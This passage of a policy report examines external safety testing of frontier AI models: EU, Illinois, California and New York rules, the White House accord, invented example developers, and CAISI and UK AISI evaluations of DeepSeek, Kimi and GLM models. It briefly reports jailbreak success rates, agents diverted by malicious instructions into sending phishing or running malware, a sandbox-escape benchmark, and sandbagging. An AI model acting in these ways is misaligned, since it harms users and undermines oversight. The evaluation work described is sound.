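Buyers also can't assume that a tester with a good reputation will always protect it. Dranove and Jin describe a theory in which certifiers report accurately at first and later exploit the trust they have earned, which they can do because buyers need a long time to tell manipulation from honest mistakes. They also point to American smog inspections, where a garage can attract customers through a reputation for easy passes. METR doesn't sell its evaluations, so it has less reason to be lenient than a garage, though it still depends on developers for access.

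## Does prior testing help with the law and with government?

A testing agreement with CAISI doesn't satisfy any of the main legal duties by itself. Earlier testing helps most with the EU's Code of Practice, which expects developers of the most powerful models to use outside evaluators. Among the American state laws, only Illinois's requires an outside examination, which from 2028 will be an audit of the company rather than a test of its model. Testing hasn't been shown to help developers sell to the federal government, and the government intervened against Anthropic and OpenAI in 2026 even though their models had been tested.

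### What the EU Code requires

The AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to evaluate those models. It presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single arithmetic calculations). The Act doesn't specify who must run the evaluations. The Code is stricter, but signing it is voluntary, and a company that doesn't sign can try to show compliance in another way.

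The Code's text, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, lists four risks that every signatory must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Before releasing a model, a signatory must test it for these risks itself and also have independent evaluators test it.

The evaluators need expertise in the risk they are testing for, suitable security and, if they will see company secrets, a confidentiality agreement. The signatory must give them adequate access, information and time. It can't store or analyse their test inputs and outputs without permission, which makes it harder for a developer to learn the questions and train its next model on them.

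How much access is enough will vary. Charnock and colleagues propose three levels that they think match the Code's standards:

| Access | When it might be suitable |
|---|---|
| Questions and answers only, with minimal background information | A minor update, or a model with low systemic risk |
| Some access to the model's internals, with substantial information | A release with a significant jump in capability |
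| Full access to the internals, with comprehensive information | A step-change in capability, or a release decision that depends on the test |

This is the researchers' interpretation, and it doesn't bind the EU's AI Office. If the office took a similar view, a developer couldn't assume that the arrangement it used for its last model would be enough for its next one.

### When a signatory can skip outside evaluation

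A signatory doesn't need outside evaluators for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The reference model must have been on the market before the Code was published in July 2025, or have passed a full risk assessment. The new model must score no higher than the reference model on tests of general ability and of the abilities relevant to the risk, except for minor increases that don't materially add to the danger. The signatory must also have no good reason to expect materially different kinds of harm from the new model.

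The signatory also has to know the reference model well. The Code assumes this if the signatory built the model. If another company built it, the signatory needs all the information that a full risk assessment would require, including the parameters.

That condition favours developers with several models. Once outside evaluators have tested its flagship, a large developer can use that model as the reference for its cheaper and weaker ones. A smaller developer can't use the same flagship, even if its own model is clearly weaker, because it has no access to the flagship's internal details. Using an open-weight model as the reference would solve only part of the problem, since developers rarely publish everything else a full assessment needs.

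The other exception applies when a signatory looks for qualified evaluators and can't find any. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) summarises the required search as "reasonable efforts", and the Code gives the example of a public call open for 20 business days. A signatory that finds nobody may still release the model, but it must account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risks are acceptable.

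The shortage of testers therefore doesn't bar a smaller developer from the European market. The exception also weakens the rule, because a company that would prefer not to find an evaluator has some reason not to search hard. The company must search early and promptly notify any evaluators it identifies, which limits this problem to some extent.

Small and medium-sized enterprises, and somewhat larger "small mid-caps", may ask the AI Office for help arranging outside evaluation. The office "may provide support or resources" but doesn't have to. The EU generally counts a company as a small mid-cap if it has fewer than 750 employees and either annual sales of at most €150 million or assets of at most €129 million.

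The experts who chaired the drafting of this part of the Code said in an accompanying statement that they had assumed the systemic-risk rules would apply to only about 5 to 15 providers. They warned that the computing threshold could soon cover more than the most advanced models, because estimates suggested that hundreds of models would exceed it within a few years. They wanted the European Commission to update the threshold, consider measures of capability as well as computing power, and give developers a quick and reliable way to contest the presumption.

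### Illinois requires an audit

Illinois's SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, became law on 6 July 2026. It is the first American law to require third-party audits of large AI developers, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). A developer must hire an independent auditor every year if it had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year and has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, according to Carahsoft's *Illinois SB 315 Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, a vendor's summary. The computing threshold is ten times the EU's.

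The auditor examines whether the developer is complying with the law, as Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) explains. The developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. According to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026), this framework must cover third-party evaluations and risks from the company's internal use of its models, among other things. The law also has rules on the auditor's access, reporting and publishing results, and keeping records.

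The audit could therefore examine how a company uses outside testers. But a model could do well on every cyber and biology test even if its developer failed to follow its own framework, and the reverse is also possible.

The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the framework and audit duties start a year later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The state's attorney general and emergency management agency will enforce it. The law gives private parties no right to sue, according to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, so a competitor or customer couldn't take a developer to court for skipping the audit.

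Carahsoft lists OpenAI and Anthropic among the companies the law will cover and says both supported it. Both have already let outsiders examine their work, so an audit may be easier for them than for a newcomer of the same size. But the law exempts companies with less than $500 million in revenue from the audit, so it doesn't look like an attempt by large companies to burden small ones.

### California and New York ask for disclosure

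California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act don't require the annual independent audits that Illinois will require, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) groups the two laws with parts of the EU's AI Act because they rely mainly on developers to assess their own risks and disclose how they manage them.

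SB 53 applies most fully to developers that pass both the 10²⁶ computing threshold and $500 million in revenue, including affiliates' revenue. These developers must publish how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks and, when they release a new frontier model, report how far third-party evaluators were involved. A developer that used no third-party evaluators can comply by saying so.

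SB 53 should at least show whether outside evaluators took part in a large developer's testing, even if the public doesn't see all their findings, so the developer's silence is easier to interpret. The requirement doesn't cover smaller developers, and buyers will still have to guess whether outsiders tested those developers' models.

Two more California measures, SB 813 and AB 1405, concern AI auditors. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes new California laws, signed in October 2026, as creating a validation process for these auditors. Such a process could affect which auditor a developer chooses, but it doesn't by itself require the developer to hire one. An early draft of SB 813 would have given developers certified by an approved outside body some protection against lawsuits over harm caused by their models. That would have been a valuable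 reward for outside scrutiny, but Crowell & Moring's description of the new laws doesn't mention it.

Davis Wright Tremaine thinks that California, New York and Illinois have together created a national standard in practice, because developers of advanced models will operate in those states. Congress could still change that. A draft bill by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan would have overridden some state AI laws, but most Democrats found that provision too broad, which badly hurt the bill's chances, according to Transformer. The FRONTIER Act, which includes independent third-party evaluation, is still before Congress, according to Crowell & Moring.

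### The auditor clause in the White House accord

The White House accord of September 2026 also calls for an external auditor or evaluator, but the accord is voluntary. According to the text in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, a committee of each company's board receives the auditor's findings and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

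The accord doesn't create a government-appointed auditor or a common way of testing, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. The companies that signed plan to meet regularly to set standards, so they will help write the rules for their own audits. A company that hasn't signed may not be able to take part in those meetings. Plaintiffs have already sued over the companies' alleged coordination to slow AI development, and Crowell & Moring warns that joint standard-setting could raise similar antitrust concerns.

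The administration hasn't said how it will check that the companies keep their promises, according to ABC News. The accord suggests that its steps may be worth turning into law as the technology develops. For now, a signatory that failed to hire an auditor would face embarrassment but no legal penalty under the accord.

### Three invented developers

The combined effect of these rules is easier to see with an example. Suppose that three developers sell their models in the EU and in all three states, and that each has signed the EU Code:

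| | Alder | Birch | Cedar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last year's revenue | $20 billion | $300 million | $5 million |
| Computing operations used to train its largest model | 5 × 10²⁶ | 3 × 10²⁵ | 10²⁴ |
| Existing external testing | CAISI agreement; METR tests some models | None | None |
| Signed the White House accord? | Yes | No | No |

Birch's model used three times the EU threshold for computing power but less than a third of the American one, and Cedar's model is below both.

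**Alder** has the most obligations. Its CAISI agreement gives it a head start in Europe, because it already has a safeguards-off version of its model and staff who know how to work with testers. But according to Tom's Hardware, CAISI mainly tests for cyber, biological and chemical risks, while the EU Code also covers loss of control and manipulation. METR could help with loss of control, but Alder would still need somebody to test for manipulation.

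The CAISI test might not fully satisfy the Code even on cyberattacks. The Code's section on independent evaluators doesn't exclude government bodies, but Alder would need results it could use in its report to the AI Office, and a classified result would be of little use there. The tester would also need enough time, and CAISI's published terms don't guarantee the Code's usual 20 business days.

The CAISI agreement wouldn't replace the annual audit in Illinois, because CAISI tests models and doesn't certify compliance with state law. The auditor Alder hires under the accord might be more useful, because Alder could extend the same work to cover the Illinois audit if the auditor met the state's requirements for independence. The accord sets no deadline for hiring an auditor, but Reuters reported that the signatories later told the administration they would do so by 31 December 2026, a year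 before the Illinois audit duty begins. In California and New York, Alder would only have to describe testing that it already does.

**Birch** does not have to undergo an audit in Illinois or make the disclosures about outside evaluators that SB 53 requires of large developers. If it trained its next model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations, it would exceed the American computing threshold and have to report serious safety incidents, but would still be exempt from the audit because of its revenue.

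In Europe, though, Birch has the same basic duty as Alder but lacks Alder's existing relationships. Suppose, purely for illustration, that outside evaluation costs $1 million per model. That would be 0.005% of Alder's yearly revenue and about 0.33% of Birch's, a share roughly 67 times as large.

Time could be a bigger problem. A public call of 20 business days, followed by 20 business days of testing, takes eight weeks. Birch can hold the call while still training the model, but it has to plan for this, and it may not know which evaluators would be willing to work with it. If it found none, it could use the Code's exception and release the model after a more cautious risk assessment.

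Birch is too small for the American audit rules. It also probably can't get the AI Office's help for small companies, because its $300 million in revenue is well above the EU's €150 million limit on sales. It might still qualify under the alternative limit on assets, but only if it owned unusually little for an AI company with that much revenue.

None of these rules requires Cedar to arrange external testing. If Cedar is at a disadvantage, it will be with customers who want evidence of testing.

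| Rule | Alder | Birch | Cedar |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code | Needs outside evaluators; existing tests cover some risks | Needs outside evaluators, unless an exception applies | No duty |
| Illinois SB 315 | Annual audit from 2028; the CAISI agreement doesn't satisfy it | No audit | No duty |
| California SB 53 | Must disclose its use of outside evaluators | Exempt from the large developers' disclosures | No duty |
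| New York RAISE Act | Must disclose how it manages risks | Below the thresholds | No duty |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | May affect its choice of auditor | May matter if it hires an auditor | May matter if it hires an auditor |
| White House accord | Promised an external auditor; the CAISI agreement doesn't satisfy this | Not a signatory | Not a signatory |

Birch is the most exposed of the three in that it has the widest gap between the testing it must arrange and the testing it already has, though it isn't the most heavily regulated. Its problem is limited to Europe, and it can't lose access to that market just because every tester turned it down, since the Code makes an exception for failed searches.

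Growth would make Birch's position harder. If its revenue rose from $300 million in 2028 to $550 million in 2029, and it had also trained a model above 10²⁶ operations, it would need its first Illinois audit in 2030. Alder would by then have had two annual audits. A developer in Birch's position would be wise to look for an auditor before the requirement applies to it.

### Does testing help developers sell to the government?

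In March 2026 CAISI partnered with the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for federal agencies, to develop ways to evaluate AI systems. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reports the partnership but describes no rule favouring companies with testing agreements. No public rule appears to require a company to have a CAISI agreement before selling to the federal government, or to give it extra credit for having one.

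Earlier purchases also suggest that the government didn't require a testing agreement. In 2025 the GSA arranged for federal agencies to use AI products from Google, Microsoft, xAI and Meta, none of which had signed a testing agreement with CAISI at the time.

A testing agreement doesn't guarantee government sales, either. Anthropic had worked with the centre since 2024, but in March 2026 the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk after it refused to relax its safeguards on autonomous weapons. According to Tom's Hardware, President Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth outlined a six-month phase-out of Anthropic's tools across the government. A federal judge called the Pentagon's move "Orwellian". Two lawsuits were still unresolved in May, when CAISI confirmed that it had renegotiated its agreement with Anthropic.

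CAISI's work with the GSA could still give an advantage to the five companies that have agreements with CAISI. If federal buyers adopt methods similar to CAISI's, these companies will already know roughly what to expect, while a smaller company may have to learn the methods as it bids for a contract. The advantage would shrink if the government published more about its tests, because a company could then prepare for them without having dealt with CAISI.

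The administration's AI Action Plan also tells regulators to explore using evaluations when they apply existing law to AI systems, according to Tom's Hardware. A company's test results could therefore help or hurt it with regulators. CAISI's agreements provide for sharing information within the government, so a developer may not be able to keep an unfavourable result from a regulator.

### The restrictions on Mythos, Fable and GPT-5.6

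The Trump administration imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models in 2026. It also delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before approving it. CAISI was only peripherally involved in these decisions, according to Transformer.

The Commerce Department formally made the decision on Mythos and Fable, but Transformer describes the real process as a struggle among people with influence over the president. They included former AI czar David Sacks, White House chief of staff Susie Wiles, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and several business leaders. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick seems to have had less influence.

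Chris Fall, then CAISI's director, reportedly received a briefing on what the model could do, and later held technical meetings with Anthropic and administration officials. But it was Bessent and Wiles who pressed the Commerce Department to work with Anthropic on restoring access. Meanwhile, Ryan Baasch, deputy director of the National Economic Council, was pushing for more industry-friendly terms.

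The evidence that CAISI had little influence comes mainly from Transformer's reporting, and it is hard to confirm from outside. A private briefing could have changed an official's mind without anyone reporting it. But the account fits CAISI's weak legal position.

The delay to GPT-5.6 shows how much pressure the government can apply without a formal licensing system. The June 2026 order on advanced AI ruled out using its voluntary framework to create a mandatory licence, but for a developer that waits for the government to approve its model, the practical difference may be small. *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) points out that the government has also published no criteria for choosing the "trusted partners" that receive a model early under the order.

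#### Did testing lead to the restrictions?

Anthropic and OpenAI may have got into trouble because they let the government look at their models. The timing fits, since CAISI seems to have tested one of Anthropic's models only days before it went offline. But CAISI's tests are unlikely to have been the main cause if they had little influence on the decision.

The government also had other ways to learn about these models. Anthropic had publicly described Mythos's abilities, and British testers had published findings about it. An equally capable model from a company without a testing agreement might well have faced the same export controls, because they don't depend on whether a developer has volunteered for testing.

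Concern about Mythos may have led to more testing agreements. CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI one day after reports that the administration was considering mandatory reviews of models before release. Tom's Hardware noted that those reports cited Mythos as the catalyst. The three companies may have hoped that volunteering would make mandatory reviews less likely, which would help explain why they all joined at once. But negotiations probably began before the reports appeared, so the dates alone don't prove that concern about Mythos led to the agreements.

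### Do the tested companies gain on balance?

Prior testing appears to give a developer a modest legal advantage. A developer with a history of external testing can meet the EU's requirements more easily, has more to disclose in California, and has some practice for an Illinois audit, although it still has to pay for the audit. This saves time and reduces uncertainty, but a CAISI agreement does not replace anything these laws require.

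Prior testing is less clearly helpful in dealing with the federal government. CAISI gives developers a technical contact who understands their models, and Fall's meetings with Anthropic suggest that this contact can get officials to listen to them. But because CAISI lacks influence, the officials making a decision may not rely on its tests, in which case a good result would do little for the developer.

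The restrictions are similarly hard to attribute to testing. The restricted companies had testing agreements, but so did most of the American companies capable of building such models. Meta, the closest comparison, had no known agreement and no known restriction of this kind, but its models may have worried officials less. Because there are so few companies, and capable models attract both testers and political attention, there is no good way to separate the effect of testing from the effect of having a powerful model.

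For a company like Alder, the known benefits of keeping its agreement probably outweigh the known drawbacks, since leaving wouldn't put its models beyond the government's reach. Birch has less to gain from a CAISI agreement, because its only legal duty to arrange outside testing is European. It would get more practical help from an independent evaluator that could assess the four risks in the Code and write a report for the AI Office.

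## What external testing can a smaller developer get, and is it comparable?

A smaller developer can get much of what a testing agreement with CAISI or AISI provides, but only by combining several sources. It can pay specialists to test a model before release, run some of the institutes' own software for free, or publish the model's weights and let others examine them. It can't pay an institute to test its model or buy the classified knowledge that some government tests rely on.

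### Hiring a commercial evaluator

A developer that hires a commercial evaluator chooses what is tested and when, so the testing can finish before release. The developer can also share internal documents and a version of the model with its safeguards off, as OpenAI did for METR. The evaluator's report is usually private, and the public sees it only if the contract allows it.

Negotiating an evaluator's access is hard for a company that has never done it. Charnock and colleagues point to AEF-1, a published standard that sets minimum operating conditions for external evaluations, including enough technical access to assess the system. Starting from a standard leaves the two sides less to negotiate. They also suggest that the developer appoint one person to deal with the evaluator, although in a small company that person may be an engineer with little time to spare from finishing the model.

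The price of an external test depends mostly on how many specialists work on it and for how long. For example, three people working for 20 business days at $1,500 each per day would cost $90,000. These figures are illustrative and don't come from any firm's price list.

Running the model adds less to the cost of an evaluation than one might expect. In METR's *DeepSeek-R1 Evaluation Results* (2025), the suite had 76 tasks, METR ran almost every model at least five times on each, and no run could use more than 8 million tokens. Five full-length runs of every task would use about 3 billion tokens. CAISI (2026) lists an output price of $3.48 per million tokens for DeepSeek V4 Pro, a newer model. At that price, the runs would cost at most about $10,600.

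The whole test would then cost roughly $100,000. Covering all four risks in the EU's Code of Practice might cost $400,000. That is 0.13% of yearly revenue for Birch, the invented company with $300 million in revenue, and 8% for Cedar, which has $5 million.

An evaluator that had to design everything from scratch would charge far more. METR collected 71 eight-hour attempts from 61 human experts to compare models with people on RE-Bench, its set of AI research tasks. That is 568 hours of skilled work, or $56,800 at an assumed $100 an hour, before anyone tests a model. An established evaluator can spread such costs over many clients.

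A developer that pays for a test can make the results more believable by giving the evaluator, before the work starts, the right to publish its conclusions whatever they are.

### Asking a charity, a university or an institute

Developers can't pay METR for its time, so a smaller developer that wants help before release would have to interest METR's researchers, perhaps by offering unusually deep access or complete freedom to publish. Such an offer might appeal to researchers who have had to negotiate redactions elsewhere, but no smaller developer is publicly known to have tried it.

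Universities are more numerous and have wider interests. A university group may work for little or no fee if the project can lead to a paper, but it will test what interests it and may finish long after the launch. A developer can also use some university work without a partnership. For example, Carnegie Mellon University's ExploitBench is a public benchmark that measures how far a model can get in turning a known software flaw into a working attack.

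Government institutes also run research projects that are easier to join than a testing agreement. ElevenLabs, a voice AI company, has a research partnership with AISI. According to NIST, CAISI has signed a research agreement with OpenMined, a nonprofit. In October 2024, AISI invited researchers from universities, industry and civil society to apply for grants of up to £200,000. The institute may pay for such a project, but the project produces research on a shared problem, and the institute does not promise to examine the partner's next model.

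A company can also join a consortium. Taylor (2026), in *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful*, recalls that the American institute's consortium began with more than 200 member organisations and worked on child safety, biodefence and ways to trace the origin of synthetic material. Taylor, who helped set up the institute, thinks the consortium worked well but regrets that the institute never had the money or access to place evaluation teams inside the leading labs. Membership gave companies a say in methods and norms, which is much less than having specialists test their models.

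Developers can't choose to enter the joint exercises run by several countries' institutes, because the institutes decide what to test. The exercise that AISI described in July 2025 tested whether AI agents leaked sensitive information, assisted fraud or posed cybersecurity threats. Its main purpose was to improve testing methods, so even a company whose model was tested shouldn't expect a full assessment of the model's risks.

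### Running the institutes' tools

AISI published Inspect, its software for running evaluations, in 2024 and later added Inspect Evals, a set of dozens of ready-made tests. It has since released software for isolating AI agents during tests, a benchmark that measures whether agents can escape that isolation, and optstop, which saves money by ending a test once the estimate is precise enough. CAISI used an agent built into Inspect for parts of its DeepSeek V4 Pro evaluation. A start-up can therefore use some of the same software as the US government, paying only for staff and computing power.

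A smaller developer can't easily download the best test questions. METR publishes a small subset of its tasks and keeps the rest private, because a model that has seen them in training could score well without having the underlying ability. METR's *Autonomy evals guide* is a free protocol for testing how well a model works on its own, but METR warns that it has few tasks, especially few difficult ones, and that they aren't closely tied to particular threats.

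Small testing budgets can also make a model look safer than it is. In work with Irregular, AISI found that evaluators need to let recent models use many tokens to see what they can do in cyber tasks. A developer that stops each attempt early to save money may conclude that its model can't do something that an attacker could get it to do by letting it run longer.

A developer that runs its own tests can choose the ones on which its model scores well. According to CAISI, DeepSeek's own figures put V4 Pro about level with Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which were two months old at the time. CAISI's tests put it level with GPT-5, which was eight months old. Both sets of scores could be accurate, because they came from different benchmarks.

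An outside checker should do more than confirm the developer's arithmetic. The developer could let the checker choose the tests in advance, read complete transcripts and rerun a random sample on the exact version that will go on sale. This arrangement costs less than a full external evaluation because the developer does most of the work. It is weaker, though, because a checker who didn't design the tests may not notice what they leave out.

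### Inviting reports from the public

A developer can ask users and researchers to report flaws, with or without a reward. The developer needs a form or an email address, a clear policy on what people may test, and somebody to read the reports. Except in a private trial, the reports arrive after release. They describe particular problems but don't measure how dangerous the model is.

*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 12 reporting systems and found them inconsistent. The number of fields ranged from 7 on one of OpenAI's forms to 53 on one from MITRE, a research organisation. Only three systems let people report anonymously. Only one gave guidance on child sexual abuse material, even though attaching such material as evidence may be illegal.

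Some flaws affect many companies' models at once, but whoever finds one usually has to report it to each company separately and can easily forget a smaller developer. Longpre and colleagues built FLARE-AI, an open-source form with only six required fields that can send one report to several developers and public databases. They consulted 49 experts, including one from Cohere. A small company could benefit from such a system without having to attract researchers to its own form.

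A flaw is more likely to be found when more people try a model. If each person has a 1% chance of noticing a certain flaw, the chance that at least one of them notices it is 18% with 20 people and above 99% with 500. For a company with few users, a lack of reported flaws is therefore weak evidence that its model has none.

### Publishing the weights

Developers that publish their weights may get tested without applying, paying or even agreeing. But testers have to think the model is worth the effort, so a mediocre open-weight model could go untested for years. UK AISI chose GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro because each was a candidate for the most cyber-capable open-weight model when it was released.

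An outsider can test a model alone, as METR did with DeepSeek-R1 in March 2025, using a copy hosted by another company. METR connected the model to software that let it work as an agent. The model wrote a plan, proposed six possible commands and scored them, and the software ran the highest-scoring one. METR then compared the model's successes and failures with the time human experts had needed for the same tasks.

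DeepSeek-R1 had a 50% chance of completing tasks that took human experts about 35 minutes. The equivalent figure for DeepSeek-V3, released less than a month earlier, was about 33 minutes. On RE-Bench, R1 performed about as well as a 28th-percentile human expert given 16 hours per task. METR concluded that R1 was roughly level with the best models of September 2024 and found no significant evidence of autonomous abilities beyond those of existing models.

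METR was less sure that it had measured R1's full ability. It spent less than a week adjusting the software around the model, and scores on its practice tasks improved noticeably in that time, so more work might have raised them further. R1 had no built-in way to use software tools, and it sometimes invented the results of commands it hadn't run. METR also excluded about 3% of the runs because the hosting service was unstable. It did not check for sandbagging, where a model deliberately performs below its ability.

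In June 2025 METR published preliminary results for several DeepSeek and Qwen models. According to METR's summary, carried by the news aggregator PulseAugur, DeepSeek's mid-2025 models were at about the level of the best models from late 2024. A commenter on the forum post *How far behind are open models* says METR estimated the time horizon of Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking at 58 minutes, on par with Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

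### CAISI's evaluations of Chinese models

CAISI published its first large evaluation of DeepSeek on 30 September 2025, comparing three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. The best American model solved over 20% more of the software and cyber tasks than the best DeepSeek model, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*.

The differences in security were much larger. When testers used a common jailbreaking technique, a way of phrasing requests to get around a model's refusals, DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. In simulations, agents using that DeepSeek model were 12 times as likely as those using leading American models to follow malicious instructions that diverted them from the user's task. Some of the diverted agents sent phishing emails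 or ran malware.

CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking within weeks of its release in November 2025. The model scored 40% on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, against 73.5% for GPT-5, but it slightly beat GPT-5 on one of two mathematics competitions. CAISI also found that the model agreed with Chinese Communist Party talking points about 26% of the time in Chinese and 7% in English.

The April 2026 evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro used nine benchmarks, two of them not public. CAISI chose the suite in advance so that it couldn't select benchmarks by their results. These are six of the nine:

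| Benchmark | What it tests | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking challenges | 71% | 46% | 32% (estimated from a sample) |
| PortBench (not public) | Rewriting software in another programming language | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (semi-private) | Abstract puzzles | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixing software bugs | 81% | 79% | 74% |
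| GPQA-Diamond | Advanced science questions | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| OTIS-AIME-2025 | Competition mathematics | 100% | 92% | 97% |

DeepSeek's model scored far below the other two models on the first three benchmarks but only slightly below them on the last three. It may have learned more from material resembling the public tests. The gap may also have been smaller because all three models scored close to the maximum in science and mathematics, so their scores could not differ much there.

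CAISI combined the results with a method that examiners use to compare students who have answered different questions. It gives each model a level of ability, θ, and each task a level of difficulty, δ. The chance that the model completes the task is:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − δ)))

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty has a 50% chance of completing it. CAISI converted ability into a points scale on which 200 extra points roughly triple the odds of success. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. On a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro would complete half the time, Opus 4.6 would succeed about 75% of the time and GPT-5.5 about 93%.

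On this scale, V4 Pro was about eight months behind the leading American models. UK AISI's estimate that open-weight models lag by four to seven months covered only cyber tasks, so the two results don't necessarily conflict.

In July 2026 the two institutes examined Moonshot's Kimi K3 together. On average, the model reached step 17 of The Last Ones, the 32-step simulated intrusion, compared with 28.5 for the most cyber-capable American models and 11 for GLM-5.2. Kimi K3 finished all 32 steps in one of ten attempts. With so few attempts, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from under 1% to about 45%.

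*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) also reports results on ExploitBench, where K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. K3 never gained the ability to run arbitrary code on the target, which the leading models did in an average of 20 of 41 tasks. K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting the attacks.

### Were CAISI's tests fair?

The 2025 DeepSeek evaluation drew the most criticism, partly because of how the government presented it. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said it showed "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". A developer that read this might reasonably doubt that the government would evaluate its model neutrally.

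Hartford, in *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, called CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek a political hit piece. He makes AI models with few restrictions, so he has an interest in defending open models. He objected that nobody could reproduce CAISI's private benchmarks and that CAISI hadn't compared DeepSeek with other open models, such as Llama and those from Mistral. He accepted that DeepSeek's models were easier to jailbreak but attributed this to lower spending on safety training.

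The complaint about comparisons is only partly right, because CAISI included gpt-oss, an open-weight model from OpenAI. Still, one such model gives little basis for separating the effects of open weights from those specific to DeepSeek. The complaint about private benchmarks is harder to resolve. Outsiders can't check them, but publishing the questions would let developers train on them. A small safety budget may explain why a model is easy to misuse, but it doesn't make the model any less risky for its users.

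Critics also disputed the cost comparison. CAISI found that one American model cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's best for similar performance. According to MEXC, CAISI compared the prices companies charge for access and ignored the option of running DeepSeek's models on one's own computers. DeepSeek had also released newer models at less than half the price by the time the evaluation came out.

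CAISI's later work addresses some of these objections. In 2026 it found that DeepSeek's V4 Pro was cheaper than the closest American equivalent on five of seven benchmarks, which suggests that it wasn't set on making DeepSeek lose. It also reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to check that it had set up the model correctly.

The forum commenter on *How far behind are open models* had a different worry, that CAISI's scores differ from other testers' because it runs models in its own way. On ARC-AGI-2, for example, CAISI gave GPT-5.5 a score of 79%, while the benchmark's makers gave it 85%. But CAISI explains that it averages the tasks differently, which in this case lowered an American model's score. Comparing models within one CAISI table is safer than comparing CAISI's figures with anyone else's.

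A more basic weakness of the Kimi K3 assessment is that the institutes could run only some cyber tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model. They estimated K3's overall cyber ability from a single benchmark, called the results preliminary, and gave K3 a wider margin of error than other models. A limit of 100 million tokens per attempt on The Last Ones may also have held K3 back, since it needs many tokens to think.

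### What can testers do without the developer?

Testers who have a model's weights can test it in private. CAISI ran V4 Pro on its own cloud processors, so DeepSeek couldn't see the questions, change the model partway through or withdraw access. Testers with the weights can also read the model's activations and retrain it, which developers of closed models rarely allow.

Retraining matters because an attacker can do it too. In October 2026 AISI tested open-weight protein models whose developers had removed dangerous material from the training data. The removal worked, but its effect didn't necessarily last after further training. CAISI warned that anyone who runs GLM-5.2 on their own computers can get around its safeguards, even though the model seemed to resist jailbreaks better than other Chinese open-weight models.

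A tester who has the weights may still not know what the developer trained the model on, whether that included the test questions, or what the developer's own staff found. OpenAI answered such questions for METR's work on GPT-5. Nobody at DeepSeek did so for R1, and METR had to discover the model's quirks by trial and error.

Above all, a tester who downloads a model is too late to influence its release. Open-weight developers get the deepest technical examination when they can do least about the results, whereas a closed developer can withdraw a model or add a filter the same day.

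A smaller developer might get round this by offering its model as a service first and inviting testers to assess it before it publishes the weights. Moonshot offered Kimi K3 as a service on 16 July and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. The institutes released their assessment on 23 July, so Moonshot had a few days to read the findings and reconsider. It later published the weights under a custom licence, according to TechInformed. There is no sign that the assessment affected that decision, and the planned gap was only 11 days, but a smaller developer could plan a longer one.

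### The record of five smaller developers

The table lists tests by METR and the two institutes. Private firms and universities may have run other tests, which a developer might mention only in the documents it publishes with a model.

| Developer | Recent model | Who tested it, and when | Known test before release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | V4 Pro | CAISI, April 2026; UK AISI, results in July 2026 | No |
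| Moonshot AI | Kimi K3 | UK AISI and CAISI, July 2026 | No, but testing came before the release of the weights |
| Z.ai | GLM-5.2 | CAISI and UK AISI, results in 2026 | No |
| Mistral | Various | No METR report | No |
| Cohere | Various | No METR report | No |

Governments have published more testing of the Chinese companies' models than of Mistral's or Cohere's, although the Chinese companies have no known testing agreements. Mistral also publishes many of its weights, so open weights alone don't explain the difference.

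A "no" in the last column means there is no public record of a test, though a private test may exist. A developer can easily clear this up by listing in its model documents every outside organisation that tested the model before release, with the dates and subjects of the tests, or by stating that none did. If it also named the organisations it had asked, a buyer could tell whether it had skipped testing or had failed to find a tester.

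### How do the alternatives compare with a government agreement?

| Route | Timing | Depth of access | Specialist or classified knowledge | Independence from the developer | Publication | Cost to the developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI or AISI agreement | Before or after release | Often includes a safeguards-off version | Both | No dependence on fees, but needs the developer's consent | AISI publishes some results; CAISI has stopped | Mainly staff time |
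| Commercial evaluator | Whenever the developer chooses | Whatever the developer grants | Specialist | Weaker, because the developer pays | Depends on the contract | Perhaps $100,000 per subject (illustrative estimate) |
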